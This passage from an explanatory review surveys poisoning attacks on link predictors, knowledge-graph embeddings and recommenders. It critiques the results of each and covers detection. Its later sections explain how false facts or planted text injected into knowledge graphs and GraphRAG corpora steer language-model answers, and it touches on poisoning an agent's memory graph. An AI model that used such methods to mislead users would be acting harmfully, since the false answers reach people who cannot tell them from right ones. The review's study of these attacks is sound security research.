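| Network | Nodes | SAVAGE: success | SAVAGE: fake accounts | Gradient attack: success | Gradient attack: fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 7,500 | 75% | 58 | 60% | 100 |
| Google+ | 6,900 | 80% | 36 | 23% | 50 |
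| Wikipedia votes | 7,000 | 100% | 14 | 40% | 50 |

On three citation networks, SAVAGE succeeded in 80–85% of cases with 13 to 48 fake nodes. On Twitter, it succeeded in 95% of cases without the penalties for edges and accounts, but used 95 fake accounts. An attacker who has to buy accounts may prefer the version with penalties, which used 58, although 58 fake accounts are still a conspicuous group in a network of 7,500 users. The networks were this small partly because Trappolini and colleagues had reduced them. The original Twitter data had 81,306 users, and SAVAGE has to store a cell for every pair of users.

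"Success" in these tests means the predicted probability rose above 0.6. A real platform shows each user a short list of suggestions, and many other accounts may also exceed that threshold for the same victim. The experiment therefore shows that the attacker can become a plausible suggestion, but not that the victim would see it.

In *LiSA*, Zhang, Dai and Yoshioka (2025) consider an attacker who can't connect fake accounts to the victim, because the victim would have to accept the request. The attacker creates a group of fake accounts that are linked only to each other and waits for the platform's link recommender to suggest one of them to the victim. The attacker ultimately wants a second model, a node classifier, to misclassify the victim. An advertiser might want this to change which advertisements the platform shows the victim.

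These two aims conflict because the recommender is more likely to suggest a fake account that resembles the victim, but such an account is unlikely to change the victim's category. Zhang and colleagues first tried copying the victim and the surrounding network and adding random noise to the copies' features. This showed that the idea could work, but the copy becomes very large if the victim has many connections.

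LiSA instead trains two surrogates, one for the recommender and one for the classifier, and adjusts the fake accounts' links and features to fool both at once. It minimises the sum of two losses, balanced by a weight α. The first is low when the classifier assigns the victim to the wrong category, and the second is low when the recommender links the victim to the fake group. LiSA retrains both surrogates as the fake group changes, because the platform's models may also train on data that includes it. The attacker doesn't know which models the platform uses, but has the original graph, its features and some of the category labels.

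Zhang and colleagues report that LiSA works on several real datasets. It needs a recommender that compares node features as well as links. A separate group of nodes shares no neighbours with the victim and has no path to it, so common neighbours, Katz and similar scores between them are all zero.

The larger gap is between suggesting a connection and having a user accept it. Zhang and colleagues criticise the assumption in earlier attacks that victims will accept fake accounts, but their own formulation adds the recommender's top suggestions directly to the graph as connections. People may well be more willing to accept a stranger the platform suggests, but an experiment without users can't measure how much more.

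### Changing the strength of links

An attacker may not need to add or delete any links if the predictor also uses their strength, such as the number of messages two people exchange. In link-weight prediction, the model is given a link and estimates its weight. *IGA-LWP* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the gradient attack to this task. It differentiates the squared error of the target link's predicted weight with respect to the weights of the other links. It then slightly raises or lowers the most influential weights and repeats the process. In a restricted version, the attacker can change only the weights of links at one end of the target.

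The experiments tested the attack on four networks with 296 to 1,899 nodes. The networks represent connections between a worm's neurons, reactions in its metabolism, collaborations between scientists, and messages between students. With the same budget, the attack reduced accuracy on the target links more than changing either random links or links between nodes with many shared neighbours.

This kind of attack seems easier to carry out than the others, since Ana could write to Ben less often without ending the friendship, but a change that is slight in the model's units can be large in practice. Pu and colleagues convert each weight w to e^(−1/w), which keeps all values between 0 and 1. Ten messages become 0.905, and adding 0.05 gives 0.955, which corresponds to about 22 messages. For a link with one message, the same increase would require a total of 1.15 messages, which is impossible because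 the count must be a whole number.

### Transfer to other predictors

Chen, Lin, Trappolini, Pu and their colleagues all plan their attacks with full access to a trained model. Outsiders rarely have such access, so the threat to a real platform depends partly on whether attacks planned on one model also work on another.

Chen and colleagues tested other link predictors on the graphs altered by their auto-encoder attack. The changes overturned 71–100% of predictions by DeepWalk and node2vec, and 96–100% of those by similarity scores such as common neighbours, resource allocation and Katz. The rate for the auto-encoder itself was 53–70%, and they conclude that the auto-encoder is the most robust of the predictors.

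The comparison is not quite fair, because the experiments tested the similarity scores on all unlinked pairs but the learned predictors on only a small sample. In the yeast network, common neighbours correctly identified 16% of the missing links even before the attack, compared with 97% for the auto-encoder. A link that barely makes the list when ranked against millions of other pairs may drop off it after a minor change.

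Attacks on similarity scores also don't need a gradient. Chen and colleagues used a simple rule that deletes links at the target link's two endpoints and then connects those endpoints to distant nodes. It overturned 81–99% of the similarity scores' predictions but no more than about 2% of the auto-encoder's. High transfer rates to such scores are therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on another trained model.

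Lin and colleagues tested the faster version of their attack on nine other methods. The table shows the AUC for the target pairs in two of the networks, before and after the attack:

| Predictor | Air network: before | Air network: after | Blogs: before | Blogs: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL (attacked directly) | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| Common neighbours | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
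| Resource allocation | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Katz | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Preferential attachment | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

An AUC below 0.5 is worse than random guessing. The attack adds and removes shared neighbours, so it does the most harm to scores that count them. Preferential attachment multiplies the degrees of the two nodes and ignores which neighbours they have, and the attack hardly affects it in these two networks. This suggests that an attack on one predictor transfers to another when both rely on the same evidence.

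Trappolini and colleagues report that the SAVAGE attack raised two measures of similarity between the attacker and the victim: the number of common neighbours rose 70-fold and the Katz score 300,000-fold. But the pairs started far apart, with scores close to zero, so even increases this large may leave the attacker ranked below other candidates for a link to the victim.

There is less evidence on transfer between trained models. *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018), whose test task is link prediction, reports that poisoned graphs transfer from one embedding method to another. Bojchevski and Günnemann found that edges chosen to harm DeepWalk also harmed five other methods or variants, including a GNN, but they measured this on node classification. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the model's exact design, but both their surrogate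 and the model they attack are variational auto-encoders.

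## Laboratory experiments on knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph records how two nodes are related, whereas the graphs discussed so far record only that they are linked. It consists of facts of the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Ana, lives in, Leeds). Each fact is an edge from the subject to the object, labelled with the relation. Search engines, recommenders and question-answering systems use knowledge graphs, most of which are incomplete. Link prediction here means completing a fact such as (Ana, lives in, ?).

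### Scoring a missing fact

Embedding models learn a vector for every relation and every entity (anything that can be a subject or an object). TransE, a widely used model from 2013, treats a relation as a step from subject to object. If s, r and o are the three vectors, the fact's score is

f(s, r, o) = −‖s + r − o‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Suppose Ana is at (1, 2) and "lives in" is the step (3, 1), which leads to (4, 3). Leeds, at (4, 4), is 1 unit from that point, so (Ana, lives in, Leeds) scores −1. York, at (1, 7), is 5 units away and scores −5, so TransE predicts Leeds. DistMult, another common model, multiplies the three vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. ComplEx does something similar with complex numbers, and ConvE uses a small neural network.

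To test a model, researchers hide the object of a known fact, have the model score every entity as a possible object, and record the rank of the correct one. They then do the same for the subject. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by each rank, so ranks of 1, 2 and 10 give an MRR of 0.53. The attacks on these models are all poisoning attacks that add or delete a few facts. An attack succeeds if the MRR of the target facts is lower after the model is retrained.

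### Moving an entity's vector

Gradient attacks on ordinary graphs need a derivative for every pair of nodes. On a knowledge graph, they need one for every pair and every relation, or about 50 billion for FB15k-237, a standard test graph with 14,505 entities. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues avoided this in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019) by first working out where the attacker wants an entity's vector to go.

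To hide the fact that Ana lives in Leeds, the attacker wants Ana's vector to move directly away from the position that fits this fact, say from (1, 2) to (1, 1). The score would then fall from −1 to −2. The attacker deletes facts that hold Ana in the old position, which are those with a high value of

f(before the move) − λ · f(after the move),

where λ is a weight. Take λ = 1, and suppose (Ana, works in, Bradford) scores 0 before the move and −1 after it. Its value is 1. If (Ana, born in, Hull) scores −1 before and 0 after, its value is −1. The attacker deletes the Bradford fact and leaves the Hull fact, which pulls Ana the right way. When adding facts, the attacker looks for ones that fit the new position better than the old.

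Zhang and colleagues targeted 100 facts in each of two graphs, WN18 (based on the dictionary WordNet) and FB15k (based on the collaborative knowledge base Freebase). On WN18, one deletion per target cut TransE's MRR from 0.39 to 0.11, while random deletions left it at 0.36. Adding six facts per target cut the MRR only to 0.21. On FB15k, where more facts support each entity, four deletions per target cut the MRR from 0.26 to 0.19.

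They also tried changing facts about an entity's neighbours instead, which is harder to trace to the target. With five such deletions per target on WN18, the MRR fell from 0.39 to 0.35. This is weak evidence of an effect, because random deletions of the same kind raised the MRR to 0.44.

### Estimating a fact's influence

Retraining the model without a fact shows how much a prediction depends on it, but doing this for every candidate is again too slow. Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, estimated the result instead. They considered only facts that share the target's object and assumed that retraining would change only the object's vector. After training, that vector minimizes the loss, and the loss's first and second derivatives are enough to estimate how far changing a fact would move it.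 On two small graphs, the estimated ranking of candidates correlated at 0.94 or higher with the ranking from retraining.

Additions are harder to choose because one target can have 4.5 million candidates. The program therefore searches for the most damaging vector, then uses a trained decoder to translate it into a real subject and relation.

The paper's headline result is a drop of 50.7 percentage points in the share of facts for which DistMult ranks the right entity first, measured on 100 YAGO3-10 facts that the model had only just got right. Across all test facts in that graph, one addition per target lowered the share from 37.0% to 26.9%, while random additions lowered it to 34.9%.

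*Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) compared seven ways to estimate a training fact's influence on a prediction. The simplest ones measure how similar the training fact's vector is to the target's. A fact's vector combines those of its subject, relation and object. For most models, the similarity measures worked as well as estimates that require far more computation. The targets were 100 facts that the model had ranked first, so the MRR started at 1. The table shows the MRR after one deletion per target. WN18RR is a version of WN18 without its redundant inverse relations.

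| Model | WN18RR: random, anywhere | WN18RR: random, near target | WN18RR: best estimate | FB15k-237: random, anywhere | FB15k-237: random, near target | FB15k-237: best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| ComplEx | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| ConvE | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| TransE | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

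Most of the drop in MRR on FB15k-237 probably comes from retraining, even though the attack looks strong on both graphs. Deleting 100 random facts out of 272,115 can hardly matter, yet the MRR still fell to 0.63–0.75, probably because the facts that one trained model happens to rank first won't all come first in the next. The attack lowered the MRR by only about 0.1 more than random deletion did.

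Additions did much less damage on WN18RR. The most effective ones left the MRR of DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE at 0.86–0.89, and against TransE they did no better than random additions near the target.

### Exploiting logical patterns

An attacker can also push a true fact down the ranking by raising a false one, called a decoy. Suppose the target is (Ana, works with, Dan) and the decoy is (Ana, works with, Finn). Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, raised decoys through three patterns:

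- Symmetry: add (Finn, works with, Ana), because working together goes both ways.
- Inversion: add a fact with the opposite relation, as when "employs" implies "works for".
- Composition: add two facts that together imply the decoy, such as (Ana, belongs to, Team 5) and (Team 5, includes, Finn).

Exploiting symmetry worked best. On WN18RR it cut the MRR by about a third for all four models, for example from 0.90 to 0.57 for DistMult. On FB15k-237 it cut the MRR by 16–25%. DistMult cannot resist this attack because it scores facts by multiplication, which gives the same result in either order, so the reversed fact always gets the same score as the decoy.

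The scoring rule may exaggerate this result. The test leaves known facts out of the ranking, so adding the decoy itself would exclude it, but adding its reversed copy does not. A real system that knew the relation was symmetric could exclude both.

The composition attack backfired against TransE on WN18RR, raising the targets' MRR from 0.36 to 0.53. The added facts improved the ranks of both the decoys and the targets.

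### Letting a language model choose the fact

*LLMAtKGE* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used a large language model to choose which fact to manipulate. The attacker can see the graph and the descriptions of its entities but not the embedding model. A filter shortlists candidate facts, and the language model picks one from a multiple-choice list and generates an explanation for its choice.

One deletion per target on WN18RR lowered the MRR of DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE to 0.14–0.21, compared with 0.20–0.31 for the strongest earlier attack of this kind. Results on FB15k-237 were again close to those of random deletions for some models, and additions were again weak.

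One example suggests why deletion works so well on WN18RR. To hide the fact that "feverish" is a derivationally related form of "pyrexia", the language model deleted the same fact in reverse. A fixed rule could make the same sensible choice. An older program that learns logical rules from the graph reduced the MRR of the same three models to 0.22–0.31.

### False facts in graphs that language models consult

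Much of the recent work studies attacks on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up information and adds it to a language model's prompt. When the source is a knowledge graph, an attacker can change the answers by adding edges to the graph, without altering the model's training data.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, tested this on questions about Freebase. Their attack has three steps:

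1. GPT-4 suggests five wrong but plausible answers to the question.
2. A second language model, trained on knowledge graphs, predicts which chain of relations leads from the question to its answer.
3. The program follows the chain up to its last relation and attaches the wrong answers there.

One question was, in effect, which languages people speak in the country that appointed Michelle Bachelet to office. The system originally answered Spanish, but after the attack added facts such as (Chile, languages spoken, Italian), it answered Italian, German, French and Spanish.

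The attacker may add at most 20 facts per question, about 0.5% of the average graph searched, using only existing entities and relations. The table gives results for four systems on the 1,628 questions in the WebQSP test set. F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that the system gives.

| System | F1, no attack | F1, random false facts | F1, attack | At least one right answer, no attack | At least one right answer, attack |
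|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70% | 67% | 38% | 86% | 76% |
| SubgraphRAG | 67% | 66% | 50% | 80% | 76% |
| GCR | 71% | 70% | 64% | 90% | 86% |
| G-retriever | 52% | 52% | 46% | 72% | 67% |

The last two columns show that the attack mostly adds wrong answers alongside the right ones. That still misleads a user who can't tell them apart.

RoG's poor result may be partly due to the test design. Zhao and colleagues call their attacker black-box, but it uses RoG's own published model to predict the chains in the second step, so it had unusually good information about which chains RoG would follow. Using GPT-4 to write RoG's final answers didn't help much, since F1 still fell from 61% to 37%. Even the newest model in these tests, DeepSeek-V3, is now old, and current models may handle conflicting facts differently.

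The experiments also used small graphs extracted in advance around each question, so they don't show how well the attack would work in a search of all of Freebase.

### Writing text that becomes a graph

Many systems build their graphs automatically. In GraphRAG, a language model reads a collection of documents, extracts entities and relations, and summarises groups of related entities. An attacker can create false edges in such a graph by writing text that the model reads.

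This extraction step gives some protection. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an older attack that plants passages containing a wrong answer. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the attack succeeded 88% of the time against a system that retrieves plain text and 58% of the time against GraphRAG. The extracting model sometimes drops or corrects false statements, and retrieval favours well-connected entities, whereas newly planted entities are not well connected.

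Liang and colleagues' own attack, GRAGPoison, targets relations that several questions depend on. For example, questions about how to detect and how to stop the Stuxnet malware may both depend on the fact that it uses a technique called DLL injection. The attacker writes text saying that Stuxnet uses a different technique, then adds text connecting that technique to other entities so that the system is more likely to retrieve it. Liang and colleagues report success rates of up to 98%. In the untargeted version of the test, any wrong answer counts as a success, even if the system would have made the same mistake without the attack.

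In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) write text that starts from the true fact and invents a dated series of events ending in the false one, so the language model treats the false fact as an update. The text also links the planted entities to ones already in the graph. They report higher success rates than those of earlier attacks.

A stricter test found a much smaller effect. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) registered its hypotheses and scoring rules before attacking a system that answers questions about UK building rules. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and wasn't a refusal. An attack in the style of GRAGPoison succeeded on 22 of 150 questions, while ordinary text poisoning with the same budget succeeded on 33, contrary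 to the paper's prediction that the graph would be the easier target.

### Who could make these edits, and who might notice

Anyone can contribute to open knowledge bases such as Wikidata, but Zhao and colleagues note that deleting facts often requires extra permissions. This hinders the attacks on embedding models, which work best when they delete facts and are often weak when they add them. Retrieval attacks are more practical for an ordinary contributor because one added fact can go straight into the prompt, without having to outweigh thousands of others in training.

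Attackers who only write text need even less access. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who plants text on sites that automated systems are likely to collect, such as Wikipedia. Organisations that assemble documents from many sources are also exposed. The researcher He points out that building rules are amended often, and a forger could imitate these amendments. *ShadowMerge* (2026) considers AI agents that store their memories as a graph. The attacker can't insert documents or edit the graph, and has to work through the agent's ordinary process for saving memories.

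None of these experiments submits false facts to a live knowledge base or measures how long they survive human review. Zhang and colleagues call their budgets small enough to go unnoticed, but they didn't test this with reviewers. Zhao and colleagues avoid new entities for the same reason, yet an editor with basic knowledge of Chile would remove a claim that its official language is Dutch. False facts about obscure subjects might last longer.

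Software could direct reviewers to suspicious facts. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted one random false fact near each of 100 true ones, then looked for the neighbour with the least influence on the model's prediction. This identified the false fact in up to 55% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. They assumed that each neighbourhood contained exactly one error. A false fact designed to have a large influence would be harder to find this way.

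Automatically extracted graphs are also hard to review. In the system He tested, the graph's descriptions of entities and relations don't record which document they came from, so a reviewer can't trace a false description to its source from the graph alone.

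## Laboratory experiments on a random-walk recommender

A shop's user-item graph is easier to alter than most knowledge graphs, because anyone who opens an account can add edges. The first attacks with fake accounts used simple methods that did not depend on how the recommender worked. Fang and colleagues later designed fake accounts to attack one algorithm, a random walk on the graph, and compared them with the earlier methods.

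### Fake profiles that ignore the algorithm

In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) tested two attacks using a million ratings of 3,404 films from the website MovieLens. In both, each fake user gives the target films the highest rating. In the random attack, the fake user rates all other films at random around the site-wide average of 3.6 stars. In the average attack, those ratings vary around each film's own average, which makes the fake user resemble a larger number of real users.

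The recommenders were two neighbourhood methods. A user-based method predicts Ana's rating of a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes, while an item-based method predicts it from her own ratings of similar films. On the user-based system, an average user's top 40 recommendations included 0.57 target films, out of a possible 22, before the attack and about 11.5 after 100 fake users had carried out the average attack. On the item-based system, the figure rose only from 0.24 to about 0.52. In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005) attribute the difference to the fact that an attacker can write a whole user profile but can only add to an item's existing ratings.

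The 100 fake users amounted to 1.3% of the number of real users, but each rated every film. Together they added about 340,000 ratings, a third as many as all the real users had given. Lam and Riedl concede that accounts with so many ratings would be easy to spot. But the system's average prediction error rose by at most 0.023 stars, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy could miss the attack.

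Later recipes need fewer ratings or less knowledge. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, describe two of them, the bandwagon and segment attacks:

| Attack | Filler items | Their ratings | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any | around the site-wide average | the site-wide average |
| Average | any | around each item's average | the average of each filler item |
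| Bandwagon | some bestsellers, plus random items | highest for bestsellers, otherwise as in the random attack | which items are popular |
| Segment | favourites of one group, plus random items | highest for favourites, lowest for the rest | what the group likes |

The segment attack works on item-based systems because it makes the target item look similar to items that the targeted users already rate highly. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, aimed it at users who had rated at least three of five horror films highly. About ten fake profiles, 1% of the number of real users, raised the item-based predictions for these users by about 0.6 stars. The average effect on all users was unremarkable. A longer study by the same researchers, *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), concludes that both user-based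 and item-based methods are highly vulnerable to specific attacks.

### Random walk with restart

To make recommendations for Ana, the recommender that Fang and colleagues attacked starts a random walker at Ana's node. At each step the walker returns there with probability α, the restart probability, and otherwise follows an edge at random, favouring edges with high ratings. In the long run, the share of time it spends at each node satisfies

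p = (1 − α)·Q·p + α·e.

Here p lists the share for every node, and e is 1 for Ana and 0 for every other node. The entry of Q in row x and column y is the chance of stepping from y to x, which is the rating on their edge divided by the sum of the ratings on y's edges. A program can solve the equation by starting with any set of shares and repeatedly applying the right-hand side until the shares stop changing. It then recommends the items with the largest shares among those Ana hasn't rated.

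In this example, the four shoppers from the beginning rate every purchase 3 out of 5. Ana has a tent and a stove, Ben has a tent, a stove and a lamp, Cleo has a stove and a lamp, and Dan has a tent and a kettle. With α = 0.3, the walker spends 4.2% of its time at the lamp and 1.9% at the kettle, so the recommender shows Ana the lamp.

The three-step routes account for most of this gap. To reach the kettle in three steps, the walker has to choose the tent (1/2), then Dan (1/3), then the kettle (1/2). If no restart interrupts it, the chance is 1/12, or 8.3%. The three routes of that length to the lamp have a combined chance of 19.4%.

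Now the kettle's maker opens one fake account, which rates the stove 3 and the kettle 5. This creates a route from Ana through the stove and the fake account to the kettle, with a chance of 1/2 × 1/4 × 5/8, or 7.8%, which brings the kettle's total to 16.1%. The fake account also takes a quarter of the walks that leave the stove. Some of these would have reached the lamp through Ben or Cleo, so the lamp's total falls to 16.0%. Solving the full equation, which includes longer routes and restarts, gives 3.8% for the kettle and 3.4% for the lamp, so the recommender now shows Ana the kettle.

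### Choosing the filler items

In a real shop, the attacker has thousands of filler items to choose from but can pick only n for each of the m fake users. Fang and colleagues couldn't maximise the target's hit ratio exactly, partly because it changes in jumps. A small change to a rating usually leaves every recommendation list unchanged, so the gradient doesn't show which way to adjust the ratings.

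They replaced the hit ratio with a loss that changes smoothly. For a user u with recommendation list L, the loss is the sum of g(pᵢ − pₜ) over the items i in L, where pᵢ and pₜ are the walker's shares for item i and the target t, and

g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/b)).

The value of g is close to 1 when the target is far behind a recommended item, 0.5 when they are level, and close to 0 when the target is far ahead. The width b, which Fang and colleagues set at 0.01, determines how sharply g changes. If Ana's list contains only the lamp, the loss is 0.91 before the attack and 0.41 after it. Because the loss counts every item on the list, the attacker can also lower it by moving the target closer to the top.

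The program creates the fake users one at a time:

1. It gives the new user an adjustable weight for every item, anywhere between 0 and the highest rating.
2. It adds up the losses of all real users who haven't rated the target, and calculates how this total would change with each weight.
3. It adjusts the weights to reduce ‖w‖² + λ·(total loss), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Any weight that leaves the permitted range goes back to the nearest limit. The program repeats this step many times.
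4. It picks the n items with the largest weights as filler items. Their ratings are random draws from a normal distribution fitted to the real ratings of each item. The target gets the highest rating.
5. It adds the finished user to the graph and starts on the next one.

The ‖w‖² term penalizes large weights spread over many items, but only step 4 enforces the limit of n. Adding users one at a time is another greedy search, so it can miss better combinations.

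Step 4 discards the weights because Fang and colleagues consider them too approximate to use as ratings. The finished attack is therefore an average attack with carefully chosen filler items, and any advantage over the ordinary average attack comes from that choice.

### Relative and absolute gains

Fang and colleagues tested the attack on the film and Amazon video datasets described earlier, by default with ten filler items per fake user, ten recommendations per real user and α = 0.3. The attacker knew the algorithm and the value of α. The table shows the target's hit ratio, averaged over ten targets, with fake users equal to 1% or 5% of the real ones:

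| Target | No attack | Random attack, 1% | Optimised attack, 1% | Random attack, 5% | Optimised attack, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any film | 0.22% | 0.30% | 0.69% | 0.52% | 1.68% |
| Film with at most five ratings | 0% | 0% | 0.42% | 0% | 1.31% |
| Any video | 0.19% | 3.77% | 6.25% | 26.92% | 29.66% |
| Video with at most five ratings | 0.01% | 3.17% | 5.76% | 25.00% | 28.45% |

The 580-fold increase highlighted in the abstract comes from the last row. With 1% fake users, an unpopular video's reach rose from about 0.01% of users to 5.8%, or roughly 290 people. That is a substantial gain for 51 fake accounts, but the multiple is so large mainly because almost nobody saw the video before. The multiple is also imprecise because the published starting value is rounded to 0.0001, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 380 to 1,150. By the same calculation, the random attack achieved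 a 317-fold increase without any optimisation.

Optimisation clearly helped on the film data. With 5% fake users, the optimised attack had more than three times the hit ratio of the random attack, and it promoted unpopular films that the random attack never got onto anyone's list. But its hit ratio of 1.68% amounts to only about 16 of the 943 users, compared with five for the random attack.

On the video data, the attacks reached far more people, but the relative advantage of optimisation shrank as the number of fake users grew. With 0.5% fake users, the optimised attack reached 3.2% of users and the average attack 1.9%. With 5%, the figures were 29.7% and 27.7%. Each figure is an average over only ten targets, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Choosing filler items carefully seems most useful to an attacker who can create only a few accounts.

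The optimised attack also had a much larger relative advantage when the target had to be at the top of the list. With 3% fake users and one recommendation per person, it reached 6.7% of video users, against 4.8% for the best alternative. With 20 recommendations per person, the figures were 23.1% and 21.4%.

Two of the alternative attacks were at a disadvantage. The co-visitation attack was designed for recommenders that count which items people view together. The bandwagon attack was a modified version that chose one of its ten filler items for a high average rating, such as 5, instead of for popularity. Items with a perfect average often have very few ratings, so this version probably lacked the original's main strength, its use of items that many people have rated.

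In the blog post *Attacking recommender systems*, Linden (2007) argued that spam is less profitable in a personalised system than in a public ranking, because it reaches only users whose tastes resemble those of the fake accounts. The film results fit this argument, but on the video data even the random attack reached a quarter of all users.

### Transfer to other settings and algorithms

An outsider is unlikely to know the restart probability, α. Fang and colleagues planned the attack for α = 0.3 and tested it on recommenders with other values. The hit ratio was highest when the recommender also used 0.3, but the attack still worked at the other values. They write that it also remained much more effective than the alternatives, but they compare it only with the alternatives' results at α = 0.3.

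The experiments also tested whether the fake users would work against matrix factorisation. On the video data, 1% fake users raised the target's hit ratio from 0.01% to between 41.4% and 41.6%, whichever attack had produced them. With 5% fake users, the optimised attack did slightly worse than the other attacks, at 58.5% against about 59%. On the film data, 5% fake users raised the hit ratio from 1.0% to 2.3% with the optimised attack and 2.0% with the others.

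So the attack transfers, but the optimisation contributes almost nothing. In all the attacks, every fake user gives the target a top rating. The average video has between four and five ratings, so 51 new top ratings far outnumber the existing ones. Fang and colleagues also attribute the jump to the target's sudden increase in ratings. An attacker who doesn't know which algorithm a shop uses might as well choose filler items at random.

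### Why sparse data are easier to attack

Real users' ratings cover 6.3% of possible user-film pairs but only 0.09% of user-video pairs. Fang and colleagues suggest that sparse data make it easier for fake users to resemble many real ones. With 5% fake users rating ten filler items each, the filler ratings make up about 0.5% of the ratings in the film data and 5% in the video data. A random walker leaving a typical item is therefore roughly ten times as likely to step to a fake user in the video data, and about one in eight of the walks that continue from there lead to the target.

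The two datasets also differ in size and subject, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of sparsity. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) examined density, size and shape (the ratio of users to items) as separate factors, and found attacks less effective on denser data. Its attacks alter a model's learned numbers instead of adding users, but it notes that earlier work found the same pattern for hand-made fake profiles.

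### Why more filler items may not help

More filler items give the walker more ways to reach a fake user, so one might expect a stronger attack. In the video data, the hit ratio did tend to rise with the number of filler items, though unevenly. In the film data, it fell. Fang and colleagues leave the explanation to future work, but the four shoppers suggest one. The table shows how much time Ana's walker spends at each item when the single fake user rates the kettle 5 and each filler item 3:

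| Filler items | Kettle | Lamp | Ana sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fake user | 1.9% | 4.2% | lamp |
| Stove | 3.8% | 3.4% | kettle |
| Stove, tent | 3.8% | 3.1% | kettle |
| Stove, tent, lamp | 3.4% | 4.2% | lamp |

Each filler item gives the walker another way into the fake account, but also another way out that doesn't lead to the kettle. The lamp is a particularly bad filler item because it competes with the kettle for a place in Ana's recommendations.

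The same trade-off limits larger attacks. Suppose each of n filler items brings the walker to the fake user with the same small probability a, and the ratings are 5 for the target and 3.6 for each filler item. The chance of going on to the target is then

n·a · 5/(5 + 3.6n).

This is 0.58a for one filler item and 1.22a for ten, and it cannot exceed 1.39a, so items after the tenth can add little. If the eleventh brings in 15% fewer visits than the average of the first ten, adding it slightly lowers the total. An attacker who picks the best items first will soon reach that point.

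In sparse data, extra filler items may still help because each one connects the fake user to different people, and the hit ratio depends on how many people see the target, not on the total time the walker spends there.

The choice of n therefore affects how strong an attack looks in an experiment. According to *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), researchers usually set it to the dataset's average number of ratings per user. For the film data that would be about 106, which is far more than the ten filler items Fang and colleagues used and would probably be less effective. Williams and colleagues instead picked the number that did the most damage for each combination of attack and recommender.

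### Detecting the fake users

Fang and colleagues also tested whether a shop could find the fake users from their ratings alone. Their detector measures, for example, how far a user's ratings are from each item's average, and how much the user's top ratings differ from the rest. It learns from 150 real and 150 fake users, then classifies each new user by comparison with the most similar examples. The shop removes everyone the detector flags and recalculates the recommendations. For the optimised attack on targets of any popularity, the results were as follows:

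| Data and share of fake users | Fake users missed | Real users flagged | Hit ratio without detector | Hit ratio with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, 1% | 39% | 4.7% | 0.69% | 0.24% |
| Films, 5% | 42% | 4.9% | 1.68% | 1.09% |
| Videos, 1% | 22% | 7.3% | 6.25% | 1.97% |
| Videos, 5% | 50% | 7.3% | 29.66% | 17.88% |

The detector weakened the attack considerably but didn't stop it. The random attack also still worked, with a hit ratio of 15.3% on the video data at 5% fake users.

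Fang and colleagues say the detector flags only a small share of real users, but because real users far outnumber fake ones, they make up most of the accounts removed. In the video data with 1% fake users, the detector caught about 40 of the 51 fake accounts but also flagged about 370 real ones, roughly nine out of ten of all those flagged. These real users would lose their personal recommendations, and Fang and colleagues suggest showing them popular items instead.

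Removing so many real users also affects the hit ratio. With no attack, the detector lowered the average target's hit ratio from 0.22% to 0% in the film data and from 0.19% to 0.08% in the video data. Part of the apparent protection may therefore come from the loss of real ratings.

In both datasets, the detector missed a larger share of the fake users with 5% fake users than with 0.5%. Fang and colleagues suggest that a larger group is more varied and so harder to recognise. The detector's features may also contribute, because when hundreds of fake users give an item five stars, its average approaches five and their ratings no longer look unusual.

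The test makes detection easier in one respect, because the detector trains on fake users made by the same attack it then has to catch. A real shop would have to guess how the attack works or find enough confirmed fake accounts to learn from. But the test also excludes evidence that a real shop would have, such as IP addresses.

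## Laboratory experiments on neural recommenders, with less knowledge for the attacker

The optimised attack of Fang and colleagues lost nearly all its advantage over random fake profiles when the shop used a different algorithm than the attacker had planned for. Many newer recommenders learn an embedding for every user and item, which makes their response to fake accounts harder to predict. In recent experiments, researchers therefore plan fake profiles on one model and test them on others, and some let the attacker see only part of the data. The data in most of these experiments record only whether a user interacted with an item, so a fake interaction is a new edge.

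### How fake edges enter a GNN recommender

LightGCN, a GNN recommender from 2020, leaves out the learned weights and nonlinear steps that many GNNs apply in each round. Wang, Liu and Shen (2023), in *Revisiting Item Promotion in GNN-Based Collaborative Filtering*, describe its update rule. In each round, the new vector of user u is

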